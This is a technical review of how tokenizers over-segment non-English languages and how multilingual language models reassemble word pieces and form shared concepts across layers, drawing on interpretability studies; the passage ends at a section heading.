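# Over-segmentation by tokenizers and where language models form concepts across languages

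## Tokens, layers and features in a multilingual language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a single byte, drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the network receives it. Tokenizers turn most common English words into one or two tokens but often split the same content in Arabic and many other languages into far more, which researchers call over-segmentation. A multilingual model, which is trained on text in several languages, processes the same meaning in different languages partly with the same internal components. When a word is split into fragments, the model has to combine them into a representation of the whole word before those components can work on it.

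### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to word segmentation. The algorithm starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol, and repeats. As a result, frequent strings become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several. Their toy dictionary contains "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A few merges produce the symbols "low" and a word-final "er", so the tokenizer can write "lower", which is not in the dictionary, as "low" plus "er". The designer has to choose only the number of merges, and the size of the final vocabulary is that number plus the number of starting characters.

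Unigram, which Taku Kudo introduced in *Subword Regularization* (2018), instead starts with many more candidate tokens than it will keep and gives each a probability. A segmentation $x_1, \dots, x_k$ has the probability $P(x) = \prod_i p(x_i)$, and training adjusts the token probabilities to make the text as likely as possible. The algorithm then estimates how much that likelihood would fall without each token, drops the least useful fifth, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. After training, the tokenizer normally picks the most probable segmentation.

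Unigram and BPE compress text about equally well. Land and Pinter (2025), in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, trained both on 300-megabyte collections in six languages, with vocabularies of about 32,000 entries. Unigram needed an average of 54.0 million tokens per collection and BPE 53.8 million. But in English, Unigram split words at 61% of the boundaries between morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), compared with 19% for BPE. Two tokenizers with nearly the same token count can therefore differ widely in how well their tokens match morphemes, and counting tokens per word doesn't measure this difference.

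Whichever algorithm developers use, they fix the tokenizer's vocabulary before they start to train the model. The model's first and last components have one row of numbers for every vocabulary entry, so changing the vocabulary later requires retraining at least those components. A string that was rare in the tokenizer's training text therefore stays split into several tokens, however much text in its language the model is trained on. This happens in English too. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

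### From token to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. First an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2 model). This vector is the start of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running state, one per token position, to which every layer adds its result. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write this as a sum. The state $r$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ equals the state one layer earlier plus an update $g_\ell$, which depends on the earlier layer's states at positions 1 to $i$:

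$$r_{\ell,i} = r_{\ell-1,i} + g_\ell(r_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, r_{\ell-1,i})$$

The update $g_\ell$ has two parts. Attention takes information from one token's residual stream and adds it to another's. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the state at each position separately, so only attention can bring the pieces of a word together in the process researchers call detokenization.

As the equation shows, attention also runs in one direction, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The first token of "Colosseum" has no access to the other three, so the model can represent the whole word only at its last token or later. Experimenters usually look for a word's meaning there.

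After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix (the "unembedding") to get a score for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. To produce a longer text, the system chooses a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

The number of layers does not depend on the input. The Llama-2 models have 32, 40 or 80 layers depending on size, and in the smallest one a word of six tokens passes through the same 32 layers as a word of one token. Extra tokens add computation because each has its own column of states, but they do not add depth because the columns run side by side. Layer 10 at one position can use the output of layer 9 at earlier positions, but not the output of any higher layer.

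A model has a fixed number of layers in which to join tokens, work with meaning and prepare output. The layers that join tokens are probably not entirely lost to the other jobs, because one layer can do more than one job at a time. Still, if a word's meaning first becomes available at layer 8 instead of layer 3, five fewer layers remain in which to use it.

### Features and how researchers find them

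*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the neurons in an MLP as typically performing several unrelated functions, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that appear in response to one recognisable property of the text, such as a particular word, a sentiment or an intermediate step of reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this notion is still fuzzy.

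The sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to disentangle overlapping features. It is a small second network that takes a vector from inside the model, expands it into a much longer list of feature values, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Its training penalises active features, so only a few are above zero at any moment, and a person can often label these by looking at the texts that activate them.

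A transcoder has the same design but another target. Instead of rebuilding the vector it received, it predicts the output of an MLP from the MLP's input, so its features stand for steps of computation as well as content. The cross-layer version, which Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained on small multilingual models, computes features $z_\ell$ from the MLP input $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and lets them contribute to that layer and every later one:

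$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{enc}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{dec}^{\ell'}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ come from training, and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ is the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell'$.

Lindsey and colleagues used such a transcoder, with 30 million features, on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted the model in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small", and found a group of antonym features in the middle layers. When they replaced these with synonym features from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. Features that activate for the same meaning in several languages are called shared features.

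The researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. This omission matters for fragmented words because the model uses attention to join the fragments.

### Reading a layer and swapping its contents

The logit lens takes less computation to inspect a model's intermediate layers. It applies the output matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, as though that layer were the last, and produces a readable ranking of vocabulary entries. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 a list of French words with Chinese translations, ending in "fleur" with its translation missing. At the final layer the top token was "花", the correct answer, but in some earlier layers it was the English "flower". Across all their prompts for translation into Chinese,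 neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end.

A token's high rank in the lens suggests that the model uses it but doesn't prove it. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. Over-segmented languages are harder to study this way because the lens can show only vocabulary entries, so a word without its own entry can appear at best as its first piece. For their main results, Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2 and have single-token English translations. This made the lens output easier to read, but it also means that the best-known evidence for a detour through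 English comes from answers that the tokenizer doesn't split.

Activation patching is a causal test of a model's internal states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a form in which a researcher saves internal states from a run on one input, writes them over the corresponding states in a run on another input, and observes how the output changes.

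In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied internal states between two translation prompts in the 32-layer Llama-2. The source prompt asked for the German word for "book" to be translated into Italian, and the target prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" to be translated into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. When they copied at layers up to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". Between layers 12 and 16 it gave "limone", Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 17 it gave "libro", Italian for "book". At that token position, the model settled the output language several layers before the concept, and the experimenters could change the language without changing the concept. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues cite parallel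 work on factual recall that found the reverse.

### The three-stage picture

Results like these have led to a standard account of how a multilingual model uses its layers. The early layers map the tokens of a particular language into a common space, the middle layers process meaning in a form that many languages share, and the late layers turn the result into tokens of the output language. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) gave an early version, in which the model interprets the query, solves the task largely in English while drawing on multilingual knowledge, and then returns to the user's language. Wendler and colleagues instead describe an input space, a concept space and an output space. They interpret the middle layers as holding concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, rather than an English translation. *Language Defaults Before Content*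 (2026) still summarises the field using three stages, while *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) divides the last stage in two.

Researchers do not agree on the layer at which the middle stage begins. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) splits a 24-layer model into layers 0–9, 10–15 and 16–23, based on the model's observable behaviour. In the Finnish–English models of *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), the similarity between translated sentences rises between layers 4 and 6 and drops after layer 22. Part of that rise has little to do with meaning, because the middle layers push all sentences into a small region, whether or not they are translations. Harrasse and colleagues found the most multilingual features around layers 5 and 6 of a 12-layer model trained without any English, and no rise and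 fall in a four-layer model. These numbers can't be compared directly because the measures differ too much. Showing that a tokenizer has moved the middle stage therefore requires applying one measure to models of the same depth.

The stages are also more mixed than their names suggest. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds most language-specific features of Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model, in the middle to late layers, and the features shared by nine or more languages in the early to middle layers. This finding fits the account of the late layers better than the account of the early ones.

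In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through the same model and averaged the token vectors of each sentence. In the first, eighth and last layers, 98 to 99% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. This rules out a middle stage without language information, but the languages could still share representations of meaning, since one vector can carry both.

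A theoretical argument suggests that a model's middle layers should carry both meaning and surface detail. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built artificial languages from grammars that shared their upper rules, which stand for meaning, but had different lower rules, which stand for vocabulary and surface syntax. The best possible predictor for such data works up from the tokens to the abstract structure, then back down to the next token. Its representations of translations are most alike halfway through, but they must still contain the surface details used on the way down. Transformers trained on the same data behaved in roughly this way. Representations of translations became less alike as more levels of the grammar were made specific to one language. Fragmented words are only loosely comparable to an extra language-specific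 level, because each level added in these grammars also replaced a shared one.

Over-segmentation may delay or weaken the middle stage. If the early layers first have to join five fragments, shared features may appear in later layers, or they may appear in the usual layers but be weaker because the word is only partly assembled. Harrasse and colleagues saw signs of the delay in Arabic, where the first layers of their model were reassembling words. A delay would make translations become similar at a later layer, while a weakening would lower the maximum similarity they reach.

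Languages with many tokens per word often also have a different script from English, less training text and more elaborate word forms. Any of these could reduce sharing between languages even if the tokenizer had no effect, so comparing Arabic with French inside one model cannot isolate the tokenizer's role. Isolating it requires models that differ only in their tokenizers. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) used this design, training 39 models of a billion parameters each, keeping the vocabulary at 64,000 entries and varying how much of it each language received.

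## Why some languages are split into more tokens

Some languages need more tokens than English for the same content, partly because they receive a smaller share of the tokenizer's vocabulary. Von Rad and colleagues varied this share. How computers encode a language's characters and how the language builds words also matter. Researchers use three main measures to tell these causes apart.

### Fertility, token ratio and byte premium

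Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that the Llama-3.1-70B tokenizer has a fertility of 1.39 on a list of English words and 2.12 on the matching German list.

Fertility is hard to compare across languages because a "word" isn't the same unit everywhere. Burmese and Thai writers don't put spaces between words, so Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, counts tokens per character instead. The result for Thai with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, 0.37 tokens per character, can't be compared with a tokens-per-word figure for English. Sanskrit writers fuse words into long compounds, so a text has few words, each with a lot of content. *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (2026) rejects fertility as a measure of cost because it overstates the cost of Sanskrit.

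The token ratio avoids words altogether. It compares the tokens that a tokenizer $T$ needs for a text $D$ in language $\ell$ with those it needs for the English version of the same text:

$$R_\ell = \frac{T(D_\ell)}{T(D_{en})}$$

The byte premium makes the same comparison with bytes, so it doesn't depend on any tokenizer. UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter. As *MYTE* (2024) explains, Cyrillic and Arabic letters usually take two bytes, and characters of the Indic scripts, Chinese, Japanese and Korean take three or four. But scripts also differ in how many characters they need. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, separate the two effects:

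$$BP_\ell = \frac{\text{bytes}_\ell}{\text{chars}_\ell} \times \frac{\text{chars}_\ell}{\text{chars}_{en}} \times \frac{\text{chars}_{en}}{\text{bytes}_{en}}$$

Premiums measured on a large collection of paired translations were 1.05 for German, 2.37 for Hindi, 2.51 for Odia (a language of eastern India) and 5.10 for Burmese. Chinese and Burmese both consist mostly of three-byte characters, but in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) an average sentence takes 119 bytes in simplified Chinese and 460 in Burmese, because Burmese needs far more characters. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) reports that Chinese takes 0.94 times as many bytes as English. Together, the two papers' figures imply a Burmese premium of about 3.6, well below 5.10, so a language's premium can depend heavily on the texts used to measure it.

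If $b$ is the average number of bytes per token, the measures are related by

$$R_\ell = BP_\ell \times \frac{b_{en}}{b_\ell}$$

A tokenizer can therefore make up for a high byte premium by packing more bytes into each token.

### One word in four languages

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured the average number of bytes per token on web text for several current tokenizers. Dividing a word's length in bytes by that average gives the expected number of tokens for a typical word of that length. The table shows this estimate for "water" with the tokenizers of Qwen3.8 and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, two recent Chinese models. Vowel signs count as characters.

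| Language | Word | Characters | UTF-8 bytes | Expected tokens, Qwen3.8 | Expected tokens, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | water | 5 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| German | Wasser | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Hindi | पानी | 4 | 12 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Burmese | ရေ | 2 | 6 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

These are averages, and a word as common as "water" or "Wasser" probably has its own token. MiniMax, though, probably splits the two-character Burmese word ရေ into four tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that its vocabulary has no token for any Burmese character. MiniMax averages 1.47 bytes per token on Burmese, and just over half of the tokens are single bytes, which fits two tokens per three-byte character. The two characters of ရေ are the bytes E1 80 9B and E1 80 B1. Since most Burmese characters begin with E1 80, the most likely split is E1 80 | 9B | E1 80 | B1.

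### What a better tokenizer can remove

Tokenizers are trained mostly on Latin-script text, so languages that are rare in the training data get few vocabulary entries. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) compares two tokenizers on an Odia sentence of 37 characters. Tekken, the tokenizer of Mistral NeMo, has no tokens for the Odia script and splits the sentence into 99 tokens. Shravan's tokenizer has the same vocabulary size but includes 725 Odia tokens, and it splits the same sentence into 21.

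Giving every language enough entries is harder, because in a vocabulary of fixed size, more entries for one language leave fewer for others. In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) tripled the training text for 44 languages on which their tokenizer still did worse than GPT-4o's. The new version beat GPT-4o's on 33 more languages but lost its lead on 8 others, and compression became slightly worse for English and the languages of India. A larger vocabulary eases this trade-off. With 524,288 entries, some spanning several words, their tokenizer encodes Hindi in 1.03 times as many tokens as GPT-4o's uses for English. But it also uses fewer tokens for English than GPT-4o's does, so its own ratio of Hindi to English tokens is 1.24, compared with 1.57 for GPT-4o's.

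Some splitting happens before BPE starts. Most tokenizers first cut text into chunks with a fixed rule, and BPE can't merge text across those cuts. GPT-2's rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. But in Hindi and many other languages of South and Southeast Asia, most vowels are written as signs attached to consonants, and the Unicode standard classes these signs as marks, not letters. GPT-2's rule therefore cuts पानी into four chunks (प, ा, न, ी), so the word takes at least four tokens however much Hindi text the tokenizer is trained on.

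Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, found this problem when adding Nepali text to a tokenizer's training data didn't improve its fertility (the average number of tokens per word). They then trained pairs of tokenizers on identical data, changing only whether the rule counted marks as part of a word. Nepali took 4.78 tokens per word with the old rule and 1.58 with the new one, while English fertility rose by 2.1%. Raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% changed fertility by 1.7% under the old rule and by 33.9% under the new one. They calculate that Nepali needs at least 4.67 tokens per word under GPT-2's rule. Llama 3 uses only 3.76, so its variant of the rule must be somewhat looser.

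This cause is easy to fix but still common. Among the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, Regmi and colleagues found letters-only rules in 63.3% of those they could classify. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps marks with letters. The Gemma 4 tokenizer file that Ollama distributes cuts text only at spaces, which also avoids the problem.

Byte fallback splits text in rare scripts into more tokens. When a character has no token of its own, the tokenizer writes it as single UTF-8 bytes or fragments of a few bytes, so a three-byte character can take three tokens. This can happen even in a script that is otherwise well covered. According to *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026), the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss models writes the Ukrainian letter ґ as two separate bytes. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) points out that BPE on bytes can also produce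 tokens that combine the end of one character with the start of the next.

But a script's bytes are only the starting point for the merges. About 95% of the characters in Thai text take three bytes, yet Qwen3.8 averages 10.28 bytes per Thai token, against 4.43 for English. Enough vocabulary entries can therefore remove most of the disadvantage of UTF-8. When the vocabulary has no room for them, a different encoding helps somewhat. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* proposes one that shortens Burmese text by about a third before any merging.

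Word structure is the hardest cause to fix by changing the tokenizer. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (2025) contrasts Chinese, which has close to one morpheme per word, with Malayalam, a language of southern India that builds words by adding one morpheme after another. A verb or noun in such a language can have so many forms that no vocabulary of practical size holds them all. Zulu, Xhosa and Shona take two to three tokens per word across the eleven tokenizers in *The African Language Tax* (2026), even though they use the Latin script. The paper attributes this to their morphology. Regmi and colleagues trained a tokenizer for each language, with that language making up half of the training text. Even with the repaired rule, Malayalam needed 2.11 tokens per word, compared with 1.32 for Hindi.

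Part of this gap comes only from how it is measured, because a language with longer words needs fewer of them. The token ratio corrects for that, but it doesn't always fall to 1, even when the tokenizer is trained only on that language. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* trained a tokenizer on Chinese alone, and a Chinese sentence still took 1.71 times as many tokens as its English counterpart. A better tokenizer can remove nearly all of the excess caused by missing vocabulary entries, bad splitting rules and byte fallback. The remaining difference depends on the language and its script, so equal token counts are not a natural baseline.

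### Qwen3 across 111 languages

Two papers from 2023 made these disparities widely known. As Gubler recounts, Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content, and Ahia and colleagues showed that users of many languages paid more because companies charge by the token. The tokenizers they measured are several generations old.

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for Qwen3, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025. They computed token ratios for 111 languages on SIB-200, a set of sentences translated into all of them. In almost every language, the text had between 0.9 and 1.3 times as many characters as the English, so longer texts can't explain the large token ratios. The table shows the 13 languages besides English that they picked for closer study, partly because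 their ratios were large. "High-resource" languages are those with plenty of text and datasets for research.

| | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Vietnamese 1.43, Hungarian 2.13 | Serbian 2.36, Persian 2.62, Hindi 4.46 |
| Low-resource | Tok Pisin 2.02, Southern Sotho 2.20, Māori 2.33, Scottish Gaelic 2.41 | Amharic 4.12, Gujarati 6.80, Burmese 9.02, Odia 9.79 |

Odia takes almost ten times as many tokens as English. Hindi takes about twice as many tokens as Māori, although far more Hindi text is available. Mehta and colleagues conclude that a language's script predicts its token count relative to English better than its resources do. Official support doesn't prevent over-segmentation either, since Qwen3 supports Odia and Burmese but not Māori or Amharic.

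"Non-Latin" is a crude category, though. Serbian, written in Cyrillic, has a slightly lower ratio than Scottish Gaelic, which uses the Latin alphabet. The four languages with the highest ratios all write vowels as attached signs, and Qwen3 very likely cuts words at those signs. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5, needs 6.57 tokens per Nepali word in the comparison by Regmi and colleagues, and *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that the two models' tokenizers gave identical output on 1,000 texts. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that Qwen3 splits nine languages almost character by character. Eight are Indian languages or Nepali, and the ninth is Armenian, whose alphabet has no attached vowel signs, so missing vocabulary is the better explanation there. One line in the tokenizer's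 settings therefore probably causes some of what looks like an effect of script in Qwen3.

Newer Qwen models do much better. Qwen3.5 introduced a rule that keeps vowel signs with letters and enlarged the vocabulary from about 152,000 to 248,000 entries, and Qwen now lists 201 supported languages and dialects. Qwen3.8 uses a vocabulary of the same size. Its token ratios can be roughly estimated from the measurements by Zhang and colleagues, using the formula that links token ratio and byte premium. The estimate is 1.7 to 1.9 for Hindi, down from 4.46, and about 4 to 5 for Burmese, down from 9.02. These are ranges because published byte premiums differ. Since the rule and the vocabulary changed together, these numbers don't show how much each contributed.

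Other recent tokenizers have not improved in the same way. For MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the same estimate is 2.6 to 2.8 for Hindi and 11 to 16 for Burmese. MiniCPM5-2B, a small model with a vocabulary of about 131,000, has no Burmese tokens either and does about as badly. Even with Qwen3.8, 45% of Amharic tokens are fallback bytes, compared with 0.003% of Russian tokens. Russian was also split into many tokens until recently. In the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, a Russian sentence about buying a train ticket takes 28 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and 14 with GPT-5's. Because current models differ so much, it is risky to call a language over-segmented without naming the tokenizer.

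### Do the pieces mean anything?

A high token count doesn't necessarily mean that the tokens are meaningless. If a Malayalam word has five morphemes and the tokenizer splits it into those five, the model receives a stem and four endings, each of which can also appear in other words. Five arbitrary fragments would have the same token count but give the model much less information. A lower count doesn't always make the tokens more meaningful. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) describes an Arabic word with five morphemes that Llama 3.1 splits into three tokens.

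Researchers therefore also measure how well token boundaries match morpheme boundaries. The best-known score is MorphScore, from *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024). For each word with a known morpheme boundary, the tokenizer gets 1 if it places a token boundary there and 0 if it doesn't. MorphScore is the average over the words that the tokenizer splits into more than one token.

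This form of the score ignores extra boundaries, so a tokenizer that splits every word into single letters gets a perfect score. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) reports 1.00 for Llama 2 on Hindi, Greek and Hebrew, compared with 0.64 to 0.70 for Gemma 3. Llama 2 probably scores higher because it splits those scripts into characters or bytes, not because its tokens reflect their grammar.

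*Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) uses recall and precision to detect such cases. Recall is the share of morpheme boundaries that the tokenizer finds, and precision is the share of the tokenizer's boundaries that are morpheme boundaries. The word "readers" has two internal morpheme boundaries ("read" + "er" + "s"). Splitting it into seven letters finds both, so recall is 1, but only two of the six cuts are right, so precision is 1/3. Splitting it into "read" + "ers" gives a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$), and is 0.50 for the letters and 0.67 for "read" + "ers".

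A tokenizer's score also depends on which boundaries the test checks. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) found that tokenizers miss boundaries between two suffixes much more often than those between stem and suffix. A test that checks only stem-suffix boundaries, as early versions of MorphScore mostly did, can overstate how well a tokenizer segments Turkish and other languages that stack suffixes. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026) notes that the second version of MorphScore, which now covers 86 languages, allows three pieces per word instead of two. Three is still too few for many Turkish words.

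Land and Pinter found only a loose link between token count and morphology in English, and results for Hindi and Marathi support that finding. Arimbur and colleagues compared one of their tokenizers with that of Sarvam-30B, an Indian model with the same vocabulary size. Their tokenizer used 13% fewer tokens for Hindi but matched Hindi morphemes less well, with an F1 score of 0.40 against 0.48. For Marathi, it used 15% fewer tokens and matched morphemes slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.52 against 0.48.

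## How early layers rebuild a word from its pieces

A language model starts with a separate vector for each piece of a word, whether or not the pieces match morphemes. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means anything like "north" or "east". The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Models usually handle such words anyway. Researchers can now describe in some detail how models join the pieces of English words, but they know much less about this process in the languages whose words tokenizers split most.

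### The idea of a detokenization stage

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "de-tokenization" in *Softmax Linear Units*. They trained transformers of up to 64 layers with a modified MLP that made single neurons easier to interpret. Many neurons in the early layers responded to the last token of a particular multi-token word, such as the "ing" that completes "Trending". Others responded to a token in one language only, so these layers do more than join tokens. The word "die", for example, had separate neurons for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Some late neurons helped turn words back into tokens. One responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers". Elhage and colleagues called these findings very preliminary because they had examined selected neurons informally.

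A model has too few neurons to give each word its own. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on a handful of neurons at a time from seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated token sequences, and the models represented a compound such as "social security" through a combination of neurons. This lets a layer distinguish far more sequences than it has neurons, but the sequences interfere with one another somewhat. A multilingual model has to fit the words of all its languages into the same neurons, which could make rare languages' words harder to recognise, though this experiment didn't test that.

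Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Predictions mostly stayed the same when the change was in the middle layers, but deleting the first layer ruined them in every model. This result alone is little evidence that the first layer joins pieces into words. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding table, so without it the later layers receive a kind of input that they never received in training.

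Lad and colleagues' attention measurements are more relevant. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it copies from each. In the early layers, the heads put most of their weight on the nearest tokens, and this preference weakened with depth. Lad and colleagues also looked for heads that specialise in joining words, using four-token words such as "refurbishments". In one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the last token of such a word attended most strongly to its first token. This pattern was absent when the last four tokens were not pieces of one word.

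### When the whole word becomes readable

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) asked at which layer a word's last token starts to represent the whole word. Most of their results come from Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

The first experiment tested whether the model distinguishes words from nonsense. It used 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, and nonwords made by shuffling the tokens while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier labelled each item by comparing the vector at its last token with the most similar vectors in a training set. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. When the classifier used the second-to-last token of longer words instead, its accuracy reached only 61%, even though those tokens also occur in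 familiar sequences. The model is therefore probably recognising complete words and not just common combinations of tokens.

The second experiment used words that Llama-2's tokenizer normally keeps whole. Kaplan and colleagues split each word into two to five tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and fed it to the model after the 100 tokens that preceded it in the original text. They then used a variant of the logit lens that finds the vocabulary entry whose input embedding is closest to the vector at the last piece, rather than the token the model would predict next. At layer 15, the closest entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases, and for 93.2% of the words this was true in at least one layer. The rates were lower when a typo such as "develoment" caused the split. The closest entry was then the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer, and in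 66% of cases in at least one layer.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vocabulary entry to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into a new prompt and has the model put it into words. They took the vector at each word's last token, inserted it as a single input in a prompt for repeating the word, and checked whether the model wrote all of the original tokens. It did so for 64% of the words when the vector came from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% when success at any layer counted. The model had never received such a vector as input during training, so this is strong evidence that a single vector can hold the whole word.

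Patchscopes failed to recover the remaining 22.6% of words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words it can recognise from their tokens. Their first experiment offers some support, since the real words that the classifier mistook for nonsense were often rare or complex, such as "Unitarianism". But Patchscopes also requires the model to spell the word correctly, so the model may have recognised some of these words but failed to spell them.

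These tests used English text. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B new vocabulary entries built from its own vectors for Arabic words. The model predicted those words about as accurately as before (41.4% against 41.3%), so it can form usable word vectors in at least one heavily split language. But they added only words the model had already repeated successfully, so the result doesn't show how many Arabic words it can join from their pieces.

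### The pieces fade as the word forms

Feucht and colleagues studied what happens to information about a word's separate tokens if the last token comes to represent the whole word. They trained a separate set of linear probes for each layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. These simple classifiers use the vector at one position to predict the token there or at a nearby position.

For most tokens in a text, the probes could still identify the current and previous token well into the network. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy fell steeply within the first few layers. It fell much less at the first and middle tokens of names. For single-token names, the probes could still identify the preceding token almost every time. The drop therefore seems connected to joining tokens, since text position alone would affect single-token names too.

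Feucht and colleagues turned this pattern into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{outside}}}{2n+1}$$

Each $D$ measures how far the probes' probability for the correct token drops between layers 1 and 9. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the last token at its own position. For the other two, probes at each position in the sequence predict the two tokens before that position. $D_{\text{inside}}$ adds up the drops for predicted tokens that belong to the sequence, and $D_{\text{outside}}$ adds up the drops for those that come before the sequence. A sequence scores highly when the probes get worse at predicting its tokens but not the text before it. For "Calgary", which Llama-2 splits into "Cal", "g" and "ary", the score is high if all three tokens become harder to recover from the vector at "ary". The incomplete sequence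 "g" plus "ary" scores lower, because the drop for "Cal" then counts toward $D_{\text{outside}}$.

The score is a poor way to list the words a model knows. On 500 Wikipedia articles, it found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but it missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many of the others were longer expressions such as "gold medalists". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3, whose vocabulary is four times larger, has fewer words to assemble and assembles phrases instead. This explanation is plausible, but a list that leaves out so many words is weak evidence for it.

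"Erasure" is also too strong if it suggests that the information is lost. In the Patchscopes experiment, Llama-2-7B could usually write out all of a word's tokens from the vector at the word's last token, so the pieces must still be recoverable from that vector, even where a linear probe can no longer find them separately.

### How attention finds the right pieces

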